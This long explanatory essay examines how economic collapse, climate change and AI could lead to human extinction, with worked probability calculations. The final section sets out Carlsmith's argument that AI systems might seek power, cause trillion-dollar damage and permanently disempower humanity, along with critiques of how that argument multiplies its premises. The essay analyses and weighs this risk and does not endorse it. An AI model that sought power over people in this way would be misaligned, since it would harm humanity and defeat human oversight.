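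Most people alive today could not feed themselves from the land. Rodriguez looked at European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, such as the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia. One of the few plants available to them slowly depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless prepared correctly. But one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of those who survived the first case, or more than 50 million people, to keep farming. Others could learn from these farmers or from books. A popular survival guide that Rodriguez checked contains almost all the facts that would have saved the explorers.

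### How few people are enough?

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest group likely to survive over the long term. Rodriguez put it at 100 to 1,000 people. One reader traced this range to Hanson and the research he cites. Hanson assumed that 100 people living close together would be enough, because groups of about 70 seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. He also mentions estimates that a sexually reproducing species needs about 10,000 members.

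The lower numbers mainly reflect the genetic variety a group needs to avoid the worst effects of inbreeding, and falling below the minimum would not make extinction certain. Rodriguez gives the example of ten million Ashkenazi Jews descended from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly. However, those 350 people could trade with their neighbours. One reader noted that biologists usually also require a viable population to be able to withstand storms, droughts and epidemics. A single flood could kill everyone in a village of 300, even if they had ample genetic variety.

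The survivors would also have to find each other. Rodriguez estimates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area roughly the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. They would meet sooner along roads and rivers or in abandoned cities, unless fear of disease kept them apart. Hanson thinks that if the survivors could not gather in one place, it might take many thousands of them to save humanity.

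### The calculation with eight million survivors

Rodriguez uses a simple calculation to show how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. If there are *n* groups, and each has the same chance *p* of dying out, independently of the others, then

P(extinction) = pⁿ

With eight million survivors and a 99% chance that any given group dies out, the result depends on how the survivors are divided.

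| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 800 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

A million people would be much less likely to die out than a thousand. Larger groups appear more dangerous only because *p* stays at 99% regardless of group size. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too high for a group of 100,000, since it means that practically none of them would manage to grow food, find clean water and survive whatever else happened.

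The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Rodriguez argues that this is reasonable because the groups would be far apart, rarely in contact, and different in their skills and resources. A drought that killed one group would miss most of the others. But Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect them all, and warns that the less independent the groups are, the more the calculation understates the risk.

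We can see how much by changing one thing. Suppose nobody knows how harsh the world will be after the collapse. There is an even chance that it will be very harsh, in which case each group has a 99.9% chance of dying out, or slightly milder, in which case each has a 98.1% chance. The average for any one group is still 99%. But for 800 groups, the probability of extinction is now

½ × 0.999⁸⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.981⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

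or about 700 times the original figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the harsh world, where the groups face the same conditions. So the calculation is good evidence that separate local misfortunes would not finish off eight million people. It is much weaker evidence against extinction from something that affects everybody, such as a new disease or a lasting change in the climate.

A financial collapse would link the groups' fates at first, because every country would lose imports at about the same time. The link should weaken as people return to local food. For example, farmers in Africa who had never relied on imported fertiliser would not suffer the same losses as farmers in Iowa.

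By these numbers, the invented history is least plausible after 2041. It has 360 million survivors that year, closest to Rodriguez's second case, and the last of them dies 34 years later. If they lived in groups of a million, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all 360 would die out is less than 3%. For extinction to be likely, something would have to keep killing people, or stop them having children, almost everywhere.

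### What "directly" leaves out

Rodriguez's low probabilities cover only extinction that follows more or less directly from the collapse and happens within about a generation. The first condition excludes extinction caused by a second catastrophe or by centuries of economic stagnation. The second means that later extinctions are not attributed to the collapse. People who quote these probabilities as the overall chance that a collapse would end in extinction leave out both conditions.

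In the invented history, the first restriction decides the answer, because the famine of the early 2030s leaves 85% of people alive and the pathogen of 2039 is a second catastrophe. Rodriguez's study is therefore relevant to the survivors of 2041, but it excludes how the trade collapse of 2030 led to their situation.

Michael Aird, who commented on the study at length, found the boundary unclear. Rodriguez excludes second catastrophes but discusses whether survivors of the second case might use weapons of mass destruction, and concludes that they probably wouldn't. Aird asked whether the low probabilities are conditional on nobody using such weapons or already include the chance that somebody does. He roughly agreed with them if they exclude that chance, but was much less certain, and therefore more pessimistic, if they include it.

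Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could launch a nuclear or biological attack. Aird replied that survivors would probably regain some of their technology, and might be able to use the old weapons before they had rebuilt treaties, chains of command or local law and order. A partial collapse, with the power still on in some places, could therefore be more dangerous than a total one. Aird's argument is especially relevant to economic collapse because a depression or a trade breakdown would leave almost every weapon in working order.

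Aird also questioned Rodriguez's expectation that fighting would mostly stop once there was enough food for the survivors. Leaders fight for power as well as food, and people who had seen billions die might want revenge. As Rodriguez notes, sociologists usually find that people cooperate after disasters, but earthquake victims can normally expect outside help.

### How a collapse could multiply the deaths

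Hanson gives a mathematical version of the idea that a social collapse can turn a survivable disaster into extinction. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that severity S exceeds some level s follows a *power law*:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

where k is a constant and a smaller α means that very large disasters are less rare. Hanson cites an α of 0.41 for deaths in war, so wars that kill ten times as many people are only about 2.6 times as rare. For terrorist attacks, with an α of 1.4, they are about 25 times as rare. If the law for wars holds all the way up, most expected war deaths come from a few enormous wars.

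The chance of extinction depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they hardly differ, a war slightly worse than one that kills most of humanity would kill everyone, and in Hanson's example the chance of this is about one in 1,000 per year. If they differ a lot, because some are remote, well supplied or well defended, the chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people alive falls to one in 500,000. We can't use data to tell which assumption is right, because no recorded disaster has killed most of humanity.

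In the second version, Hanson supposes that only one in fifty of those who survive the disaster also survive the social collapse that follows. Under the model's scaling, near-extinction would be about five times rarer (50^0.41) if the collapse killed nobody, which would make the collapse a but-for cause of most of the risk. But Hanson calls the split between direct and later deaths speculative, so the factor of five only illustrates how important a collapse could be. The disaster in the model is also a war or an earthquake that has already killed most people, so the model doesn't cover a collapse that begins in the banking system.

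### Second catastrophes and slow declines

In 2009 the journal *Futures* published several scenarios of human extinction, and those that involve social collapse also involve other disasters. *A Singular Chain of Events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) describes a scenario in which several events kill much of humanity within a few years. Civilization and technology then regress, and the population shrinks further. The remaining people are unprepared for the global environmental changes that follow, and the last person suffocates by the year 3000. The scenario in *The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009) takes only about 70 years, but it includes famine, resource wars, a series of engineered organisms and finally an impact from space.

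Goux-Baudiment (2009) argues in *Tomorrow will die* that almost no single event could finish off humanity but several together might, which is the general reason for such long chains. A scenario can show that such a chain is coherent, but not that it is likely. Extinction in Tonn and MacGregor's version would also come too late for any deadline before the end of this millennium, though it would just fall within "the next thousand years".

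Stagnation would have to last a very long time before natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes made extinction likely. According to *Extinction of the human species*, one estimate based on the survival of our genus puts the natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 per year. Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery to modern technology would take a couple of thousand years at most. Over 2,000 years, the risk would be less than 0.25%. Hanson allows up to 20,000 years for recovery by a group restarting as hunter-gatherers, which would raise the limit to about 2.3%.

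Human-made risks could be much higher than natural ones, and the fossil record can't be used to measure them. One of Rodriguez's readers worried about a scavenging economy, in which stripping a factory for metal is more profitable than running it. Local warlords would fight over the remains, and weapons would be easier to find than tools. A Happier World, a video channel, warns that 80 million survivors would struggle to industrialise again if people had already burned the easily reached coal.

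Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, summarised the chapter in a comment on the same channel's script. He thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he does not rule out either. He considers it more important which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

*Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that a society recovering from one catastrophe would be less able to deal with the next, but that extinction remains "a very high bar" even for several threats combined.

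### When would the collapse be the cause?

An economic collapse can precede human extinction without causing it. Suppose a war halts world trade and separately damages a laboratory, releasing a pathogen that kills everyone. To tell whether the economic collapse contributed, we have to imagine the same war with trade and banking intact. If the epidemic would have been just as deadly, the collapse was a side effect of the war.

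In the original history, the collapse passes this test, so it is a cause of the extinction even though the war caused the collapse. An emergency agreement to keep food and fuel moving might have prevented the extinction without preventing the war.

The collapse would also be the trigger only if it began without the war. Suppose a financial crisis in 2030 bankrupts the same state, which stops paying the guards at a laboratory, and the armed group steals a pathogen in 2039. The crisis would be the first event in the chain, and all the later deaths would depend on it. But if the state had recovered by 2035 and rehired its guards, the crisis could have contributed only through something that outlasted it, such as a sample stolen while the laboratory was unguarded.

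A comparison made before the event has to cover every route by which a collapse could affect the risk of extinction, including those that would make humanity safer. A long depression might leave less money for guarding dangerous materials, but also less for developing new weapons. Someone who claims that economic collapse would cause extinction by 2100 needs evidence that it would raise the total risk by that date. The most useful evidence would probably concern what happens to weapons, laboratories and their staff when a government runs out of money.

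## Could climate change end in human extinction through famine, war or collapse?

Climate change could ruin harvests, bankrupt governments and help start wars. It raises the same difficulty as an economic collapse, because most of its victims might die of something else. But unlike an economic collapse, it also has physical effects that could conceivably make the Earth uninhabitable on their own.

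### Could the heat itself kill everyone?

In 2024 the Earth was 1.55 °C warmer than in 1850–1900, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, considers 2.7 °C most likely, and gives about a 5% chance of 4 °C and well under a 1% chance of 6 °C. If people burned all recoverable fossil fuel, Halstead would expect about 7 °C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5 °C.

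Heat becomes deadly for everyone when the air is so hot and humid that sweating no longer cools the body. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would reach this point at about 7 °C of warming, and most places where people now live at 11–12 °C. Later laboratory tests suggest that the body fails at somewhat lower temperatures than they assumed. But 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* points out that much of the world's land would still be habitable at 13 °C of warming.

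The Earth could get that hot if it lost the low clouds that shade much of the ocean. In one simulation, these clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200–1,300 parts per million (ppm), roughly three times today's level, and their loss adds 8 °C to the warming that has happened by then. Many scientists think the simulation is far too simple. One expert's best guess was that 13 °C of warming would kill hundreds of millions of people through drought and failed harvests, leaving billions alive.

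A runaway greenhouse effect would leave nobody alive. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and evaporates more water, until the oceans are gone. This seems to have happened on Venus. Halstead estimates that it would take at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, but burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would raise the level to only about 2,000 ppm. The Earth has been 17 °C warmer than today several times without a runaway. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, notes that one can occur in some simple models, and concludes that it is highly unlikely but not impossible.

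80,000 Hours puts the chance that climate change directly causes human extinction below one in a million. Halstead built several models and struggled to get the risk above one in 100,000 "over all time". Like the lowest estimates for nuclear war, these figures are sensitive to small doubts about the models. Both would be too low if there were even a one in 10,000 chance that the models are wrong and we will set off a runaway greenhouse effect.

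Halstead calls an effect of climate change "direct" unless the immediate cause of the harm is people hurting other people. By this definition, a famine that follows a drought is a direct effect, and a war over the remaining food is an indirect one. Many other writers would call both indirect.

### Crop failure, migration and war

In 2021 Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood used 41 studies to draw a diagram of how climate change could lead through food shortages to the collapse of societies. The same year, S. J. Beard and colleagues described how failing societies and failing ecosystems could keep damaging each other, which they called a "global systems death spiral". A simplified diagram of these routes has five parts:

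- warming → crop failures → hunger and high food prices
- hunger, heat and flooding → migration
- hunger and migration → conflict
- conflict → weaker states → more crop failures and hunger
- conflict and weaker states → slower response to pandemics, wars and other threats

The fourth line is a feedback loop. The fifth leads to extinction only if another threat arrives, such as the engineered pathogen in the invented history. Richards and colleagues drew thicker arrows for links that more studies had examined, so a thick arrow doesn't mean a large effect.

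The evidence is strongest for the link from warming to crop failure. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that at 2 °C of warming, the top four maize-producing regions would have a 7% chance each year of losing more than a tenth of their production, rising to 86% at 4 °C. Hultgren and colleagues (2025) studied six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions and estimated that very high emissions would reduce yields by about 24% by 2100, even after farmers adapted.

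That is a smaller loss than the 43% in the worst model of farming without industry, which would still leave enough food for about six billion people. It is also measured against what farmers would otherwise have grown, rather than against today's harvests. Halstead cites projections in which the average person eats more than today even at 4 °C, because farming improves faster than climate change harms it. Averages can hide the danger of several bad harvests in one year, but the world has survived large price shocks before. Food prices roughly doubled between 2004 and 2011, and there were riots in many countries but no war between great powers.

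Estimates of migration depend heavily on what governments do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments, has estimated that half a metre of sea-level rise would displace 72 million people if nobody built defences. Dikes and similar measures could cut this to less than half a million. The World Bank projected in 2021 that climate change could make up to 216 million people move within their own countries by 2050. Many climate migrants would therefore never cross a border, which makes migration less likely to start an international war.

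Katharine Mach and colleagues published the best-known assessment of climate and armed conflict in 2019. They interviewed 11 experts who had often disagreed in print. The experts agreed that climate had affected conflict within countries, but thought poverty and weak government mattered much more. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of armed conflict over the previous century. They gave a 13% chance that 2 °C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance for 4 °C.

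Later research has mostly supported this view. In 2020 Tobias Ide and colleagues studied countries with large populations, low levels of development and ethnic groups excluded from power. Almost a third of the conflicts there between 1980 and 2016 began within seven days of a climate-related disaster. Disasters are frequent in large countries, so some of these must be coincidences. The IPCC concluded in 2022 that climate had a weak influence on conflict compared with social and economic factors.

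Nearly all of this research is about civil conflict, and extinction would probably require a much larger conflict. Halstead thinks the most plausible route runs from crop failure to civil conflict and then to war between states, since countries with civil conflicts seem to get into more military disputes with their neighbours. Climate change could more plausibly contribute to a war between India and Pakistan than to one between the United States and China, which have other reasons to fight.

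The evidence on weakened states is suggestive but not conclusive. If emissions and population growth are fairly high, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with 30 million recently. Kemp and colleagues show that many of these places are in countries that are already unstable. This shows where extreme heat and instability might coincide, but not how often heat makes a state fail. They also describe Caracol, a Maya city that survived one drought with few signs of breakdown but declined rapidly during a similar one, when it was also suffering from war and inequality.

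Nobody has measured the last link, in which weaker states respond more slowly to other threats. That link matters most for extinction, because the others mostly end in disasters that leave billions of survivors.

### How much of a heatwave is due to climate change?

Climate scientists have a standard method for working out how much warming contributed to an extreme event. They first define the event, for example as three days above 40 °C in a certain region. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate P₁, the probability of such an event in today's climate, and P₀, its probability in a climate without human emissions. The *fraction of attributable risk* is

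FAR = 1 − P₀ / P₁

If the heatwave now has a 10% chance each year, and would have had a 2% chance without emissions, the attributable fraction is 80%. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases. In 2016 Alexis Hannart, Judea Pearl and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, this fraction also equals the probability that the event would not have happened without the emissions.

Whether warming counts as the cause of an event depends on the question asked as well as the data. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one group of scientists concluded that it was mainly natural, while another found an 80% chance that the record July temperature would not have occurred without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that both could be right. Natural variation explained most of the extra heat, but a small amount of warming had made such an extreme much more likely.

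Researchers can sometimes extend this method to deaths. In July 2025 a team led by Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that a ten-day heatwave had killed 2,300 people in 12 European cities, and that about 1,500 of them would not have died without climate change. The team could estimate this because health records show how death rates in each city change with temperature.

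No equivalent curve exists for wars. Colin Kelley and colleagues estimated in 2015 that human emissions had made a drought as severe as Syria's in 2007–2010 two to three times more likely, which gives a FAR of 50–67%. They also argued that the drought had contributed to the civil war that began in 2011. Jan Selby and colleagues replied in 2017 that there was no good evidence that the drought had contributed to the war, and that far fewer people had left their farms because of the drought than others had claimed.

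An invented example shows how quickly climate's share can shrink. Suppose emissions raise the chance of a severe drought in a given year from 4% to 10%, a FAR of 60%. Suppose also that the chance of civil war is 5% in a drought year and 4% in any other, so drought accounts for 20% of the war risk in a drought year. If a war breaks out during a drought, the probability that it would not have happened without the emissions is about 60% × 20%, or 12%. The emissions raise the overall chance of war in a given year only from 4.04% to 4.10%.

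The second set of numbers is the hard one to get. A climate model can simulate the same decade thousands of times with and without emissions, but nobody can simulate the Syrian government that way. It isn't even clear what a world without emissions should look like, because one that had never burned fossil fuels would have had a completely different twentieth century. Researchers therefore have to imagine today's society with a pre-industrial climate. That assumption is reasonable for a heatwave, but becomes less so with each further step towards extinction.

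### The estimates side by side

| Source | Estimate | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, in 2020 | 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe in the next century |
| Halstead, direct | Below 1 in 100,000 | Extinction at any time |
| Halstead, indirect | About 1 in 100,000 | Existential catastrophe, no date |
| 80,000 Hours, direct | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Extinction, no date |
| 80,000 Hours, indirect | About 1 in 10,000 | Extinction through other threats, no date |
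| Gideon Futerman | Adds from under 0.01 to 2 percentage points | Existential catastrophe, no date |
| Kemp and colleagues | None | They call for research on extinction and lesser catastrophes |

Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that he has become less worried about climate change, for two reasons. The first is that emissions are now on a path towards the lower end of the range that scientists used to consider, which has lowered the risk. The second is that scientists have narrowed their estimate of *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's likely range used to be 1.5–4.5 °C and is now 2.5–4 °C, which shows that the risk was already lower than previously thought.

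Kemp and colleagues are more worried about the upper end, and say there is still an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. This looks too high, because the IPCC's likely range leaves roughly a one in six chance that it exceeds 4 °C, and the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C must be smaller.

The indirect estimates are much less certain. 80,000 Hours got its figure by assuming that the indirect risk was at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the direct one. An earlier version of its article put the direct risk at one in 10,000 and the indirect risk ten times higher, at one in 1,000. One reader objected, correctly, that there was no reason to expect any fixed relationship between the two. A banking crisis, for example, poses no direct risk of extinction but could make a war more likely.

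Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the article, also tried to estimate the risk through nuclear war. He supposed a 1% chance that climate change causes such a war, counting only the probability that climate change adds. This gave less than a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, so he must have assumed that fewer than one in 1,000 nuclear wars would kill everyone. Replacing that assumption with Ord's 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy humanity's potential raises the result to one in 5,000, at least 20 times higher, without changing any assumption about the climate.

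### Which disagreements are about facts?

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) objected to *Climate Endgame* largely on factual grounds. They agreed that scientists should study the worst cases, but argued that much research already relies on implausibly high emissions. Under the high-end scenario they considered more realistic, warming would reach 2.1–3.5 °C by 2100 and cost about 2–15% of the world's economic output, but income per person would still more than double in most countries.

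Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that low emissions don't guarantee low warming, and that modest warming could be catastrophic in a fragile world. They listed five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of society and people's reactions. They calculated that if each had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be 5%.

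The arithmetic is correct (1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%), but the 99% is only an assumption. The calculation also treats failure at any one stage as enough for a catastrophe, yet high emissions would not be catastrophic if the Earth responded weakly and societies coped well. If a catastrophe required all five stages to fail, and they were independent, the same numbers would give a chance of one in ten billion. The true chance must lie somewhere in between, because the stages affect each other.

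Kelman (2022), another critic, pointed out in *Connecting disciplines and decades* that disaster researchers had been studying unlikely extremes for decades. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) worried in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* that the proposed research could make people feel hopeless and do nothing. We can't judge how large the risk is from either point.

There is also disagreement about what counts as climate change's share of the risk. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, think we should ask how much climate change contributes to the total risk in a particular kind of world, rather than whether it is an existential risk. For example, 3 °C of warming might be manageable in a world with good technology, trust and international cooperation, but catastrophic in one full of conflict and autonomous weapons.

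There is a similar long-running argument about disasters in general. van Riet (2020), in *Book review of ‘Disaster by choice’*, describes Ilan Kelman's view that disasters result from choices that leave people vulnerable, and so are not natural. Malm (2023), in *The dialectics of disaster*, thinks researchers who focus on vulnerability need to change their approach now that climate breakdown is multiplying disasters. Both sides can agree on every fact about a flood and still name different causes because, as Mackie pointed out, what we call the cause depends on which cases we compare. Poverty looks like the cause if we compare a poor city with a rich one, but warming does if we compare the same city before and after a century of emissions.

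Gideon Futerman, who researches existential risk, goes further and doubts that "existential risk due to X" really exists. Futerman still estimates how many percentage points climate change adds to the total risk, though with little confidence in such numbers. Halstead and Hilton tried to estimate essentially the same thing for war. So the gap between Futerman's upper figure of 2 points and Halstead's 0.001 is mostly a disagreement about facts, even though the two describe risk very differently. Futerman's lower figure is compatible with Halstead's.

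A critic of Halstead's report complained that it neglected *cascades*, in which many failures reinforce each other. In the critic's example, an engineered pandemic and a drought strike together, a water war follows, the Indian government collapses and markets crash worldwide. Halstead replied that the report already covered conflict, food and political instability. Halstead also argued that if climate change added much risk through cascades, so would badly priced water, housing regulation and many other problems, and humanity would almost certainly be doomed.

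That last step doesn't follow, because contributions can overlap. A hundred problems could each contribute one percentage point to a total risk of 2%. But Halstead's reply raises the good question of why climate change should be more important than the other ninety-nine. The critic's story gives no reason why it should be, and it ends well before extinction.

### A war that stops the cooling

Arnscheidt and colleagues' example of a latent risk was spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as the carbon dioxide remained. If the spraying stopped, decades of warming would occur within years, which researchers call *termination shock*.

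In 2013 Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described how this could cause a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic wrecks the societies that do the spraying and the survivors face very rapid warming. They concluded that human extinction was a plausible worst case. Kemp describes a similar scenario in which NATO begins spraying after a hurricane hits New York in 2075. The spraying increases international tension, a nuclear war breaks out, and the Earth then warms by 4.5 °C within decades. Hunger and an altered smallpox virus from an abandoned laboratory kill the survivors, the last of them near Dunedin, New Zealand.

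Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock would be easier to prevent than many people assume, because countries would have some months to restart the spraying and could keep spare equipment. Their argument is convincing if a broken aircraft or a terrorist attack interrupts the spraying, but much less so if a war destroys most industrial countries.

Emissions, spraying and war could each be called the cause of such an extinction. The emissions and the war both pass the but-for test, because there would have been no hidden warming without the emissions and the spraying would have continued without the war. The spraying passes only if humanity would have survived the same war in a world that had already warmed slowly, or if the spraying helped to start the war. The war acts by double prevention, since it stops the spraying that was preventing the warming. It counts as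 a cause even on Skow's account, because the spraying was already providing protection when the war stopped it.

To decide beforehand, we need probabilities. Suppose the chance of a major war is 5% and the chances of extinction are as follows. All these numbers are invented.

| World | If the war happens | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions with spraying | 10% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
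| High emissions without spraying | 2% | 0.1% | 0.195% |
| Low emissions, so no need to spray | 1% | 0% | 0.05% |

Starting from the first row, preventing the war would remove 0.50 percentage points of risk, cutting emissions early enough would remove 0.46, and deciding never to spray would remove 0.31. Because these reductions overlap, they add up to 1.27 points, more than the total risk of 0.51.

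Spraying lowers the risk of extinction if there is no war and raises it if there is one. With these numbers, it raises the overall risk whenever the chance of war is above about 1.1%. Baum and colleagues likewise concluded, in general terms, that the decision to spray depends on whether a double catastrophe is more likely than a catastrophe from climate change alone. Someone who counts only deaths from heat would recommend spraying in all of these cases, and someone who attributes everything that follows a war to the war itself would miss the danger that spraying adds.

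### What happens after 2100?

Many of the largest physical effects of climate change will arrive after the usual deadline. On current policies, Halstead expects the sea to rise by about 75 centimetres this century and by 10 metres over the next 10,000 years. The IPCC could not rule out a rise of more than 15 metres by 2300 under very high emissions. Warming of about 2 °C might make the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet irreversible, even if temperatures later fell to today's level. The Global Challenges Foundation expects the loss of the Greenland ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest to take decades, centuries or millennia. Coral reefs, however, have already passed their tipping point.

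The possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north shows how a deadline can exclude a danger. It would cool the North Atlantic region and probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, on which hundreds of millions of farmers and their families depend. Most climate simulations stop at 2100, but in 2025 Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at some that ran longer. The currents eventually shut down in 70% of the models with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. They often passed the point of no return within the next few decades, but the shutdown came after 2100. A claim about climate disasters "by 2100" would include these cases only if the deadline applied to the point of no return rather than the shutdown.

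Slow changes are also easier to survive. Ten metres of sea-level rise over 10,000 years averages one millimetre a year. Parts of Tokyo sank about 40 times as fast during the twentieth century, by about four metres in total, and the city built defences and kept growing. Methane trapped in ice under the seabed could add to the warming, but the IPCC expects it to escape over centuries or millennia.

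The long-term effects of climate change matter more if another catastrophe occurs. Carbon dioxide levels will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to normal unless people remove the gas. So if a nuclear war or a pandemic destroyed civilization in 2300, the survivors would have to rebuild in a hotter world with less predictable harvests. Emissions from this century could then contribute to an extinction that happens too late to be included in forecasts ending in 2100.

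However, time limits don't explain why Ord and Halstead disagree. Halstead's estimate of the direct risk covers all of the future and Ord's covers only a century, so Halstead's should be higher if they agreed about everything else, but it is at least 100 times lower. Part of the gap may arise because Ord also counts catastrophes that leave people alive. The rest must come from different views about how severe climate change could be or how badly people could respond to it.

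## How do arguments about AI treat intermediate steps and dates?

People who argue that AI could end humanity have to reason about what more powerful systems would do. Their case rests more on a chain of judgements than climate research does, because climate researchers can begin with measured temperatures and harvests. Some people who argue this about AI write out every step in the chain, with a probability for each and a date at the end.

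### Six premises and one date

The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, engineering and military strategy, make plans based on a model of the world, and understand what they could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals may try to get power and keep it. The argument has six premises, which all have to come true by 2070, and each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

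| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
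| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warned that the estimate was unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The original estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%, depending on whether he used optimistic or pessimistic numbers for each premise.

People could survive this scenario. Carlsmith mentions extinction as one way for AI systems to disempower humanity, but the systems could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling things that people want. An argument for extinction therefore needs a seventh premise. If we assigned that premise Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after an AI takeover, combining it with the first five would give about 1.4%, but the last death could come as late as 2370.

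Several critics focus on whether AI systems would seek power at all. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that theorems meant to prove that systems with a wide range of goals would seek power don't establish what the argument needs. Carlsmith tried not to rely on formal models of agents that maximise a single quantity, so Thorstad's objection removes a possible support for the fourth premise but does not refute it.

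### Moving the deadline

Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. The argument doesn't depend on that date, and Carlsmith says a later date would raise the estimate.

Someone sure that the systems will exist well before 2070 can set the first premise to 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. Many people would make that change now, because AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected in 2022. But the other premises should probably change too, because earlier arrival makes a catastrophe by 2070 more likely. If the systems arrived in 2030 instead of 2060, researchers would have 30 fewer years to learn how to control them, and a failure would have 30 more years to spread before the deadline.

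We could also require only the first premise to be true by 2070 and let the rest follow at any time. Suppose that, from the start of 2022, the systems have the same chance of becoming feasible in each year if they aren't feasible already, and that any loss of power comes exactly 20 years later. For humanity to lose power by the end of 2070, the systems must then become feasible by the end of 2050, which has a probability of 46%. Matching Carlsmith's 5.1% would require about an 11% chance of catastrophe once they are feasible. Applying that 11% to the 65% probability that they become feasible by 2070 gives 7.2%. Both calculations use the same 11%, but the 5.1% figure excludes catastrophes from systems that become feasible after 2050.

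*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) replaces "by 2070" with "in the not-too-distant future". The vaguer wording is reasonable for a review of evidence, but two readers who put a probability on the new claim may be thinking of dates decades apart.

### Do more steps give a lower answer?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this kind of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Carlsmith describes three ways it could distort the estimate.

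People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards have failed, and the next one may be weaker than it looks today. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is fine for discussing them one at a time. But if each premise can be true only when the earlier ones are, its unconditional probability is the running product in the table. Someone who forgets the conditions and multiplies those six products together will get about 0.003%, which is far too low.

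People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than about 26% by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, or about 11% with ten, however good the evidence is.

The conclusion can be true even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this point, treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two.

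Carlsmith replies that a shorter argument can hide the number of things that have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many steps. In an appendix, Carlsmith repeats the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is only weak evidence against a bias, since Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and already knew the first answer. According to the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah filled in the original premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. But Shah used the same premises, so any bias caused by the number of premises would have affected both estimates.

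Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that survival requires many things to go right. If humanity has to succeed at four tasks and has an 80% chance at each, its chance of survival is only 41%.

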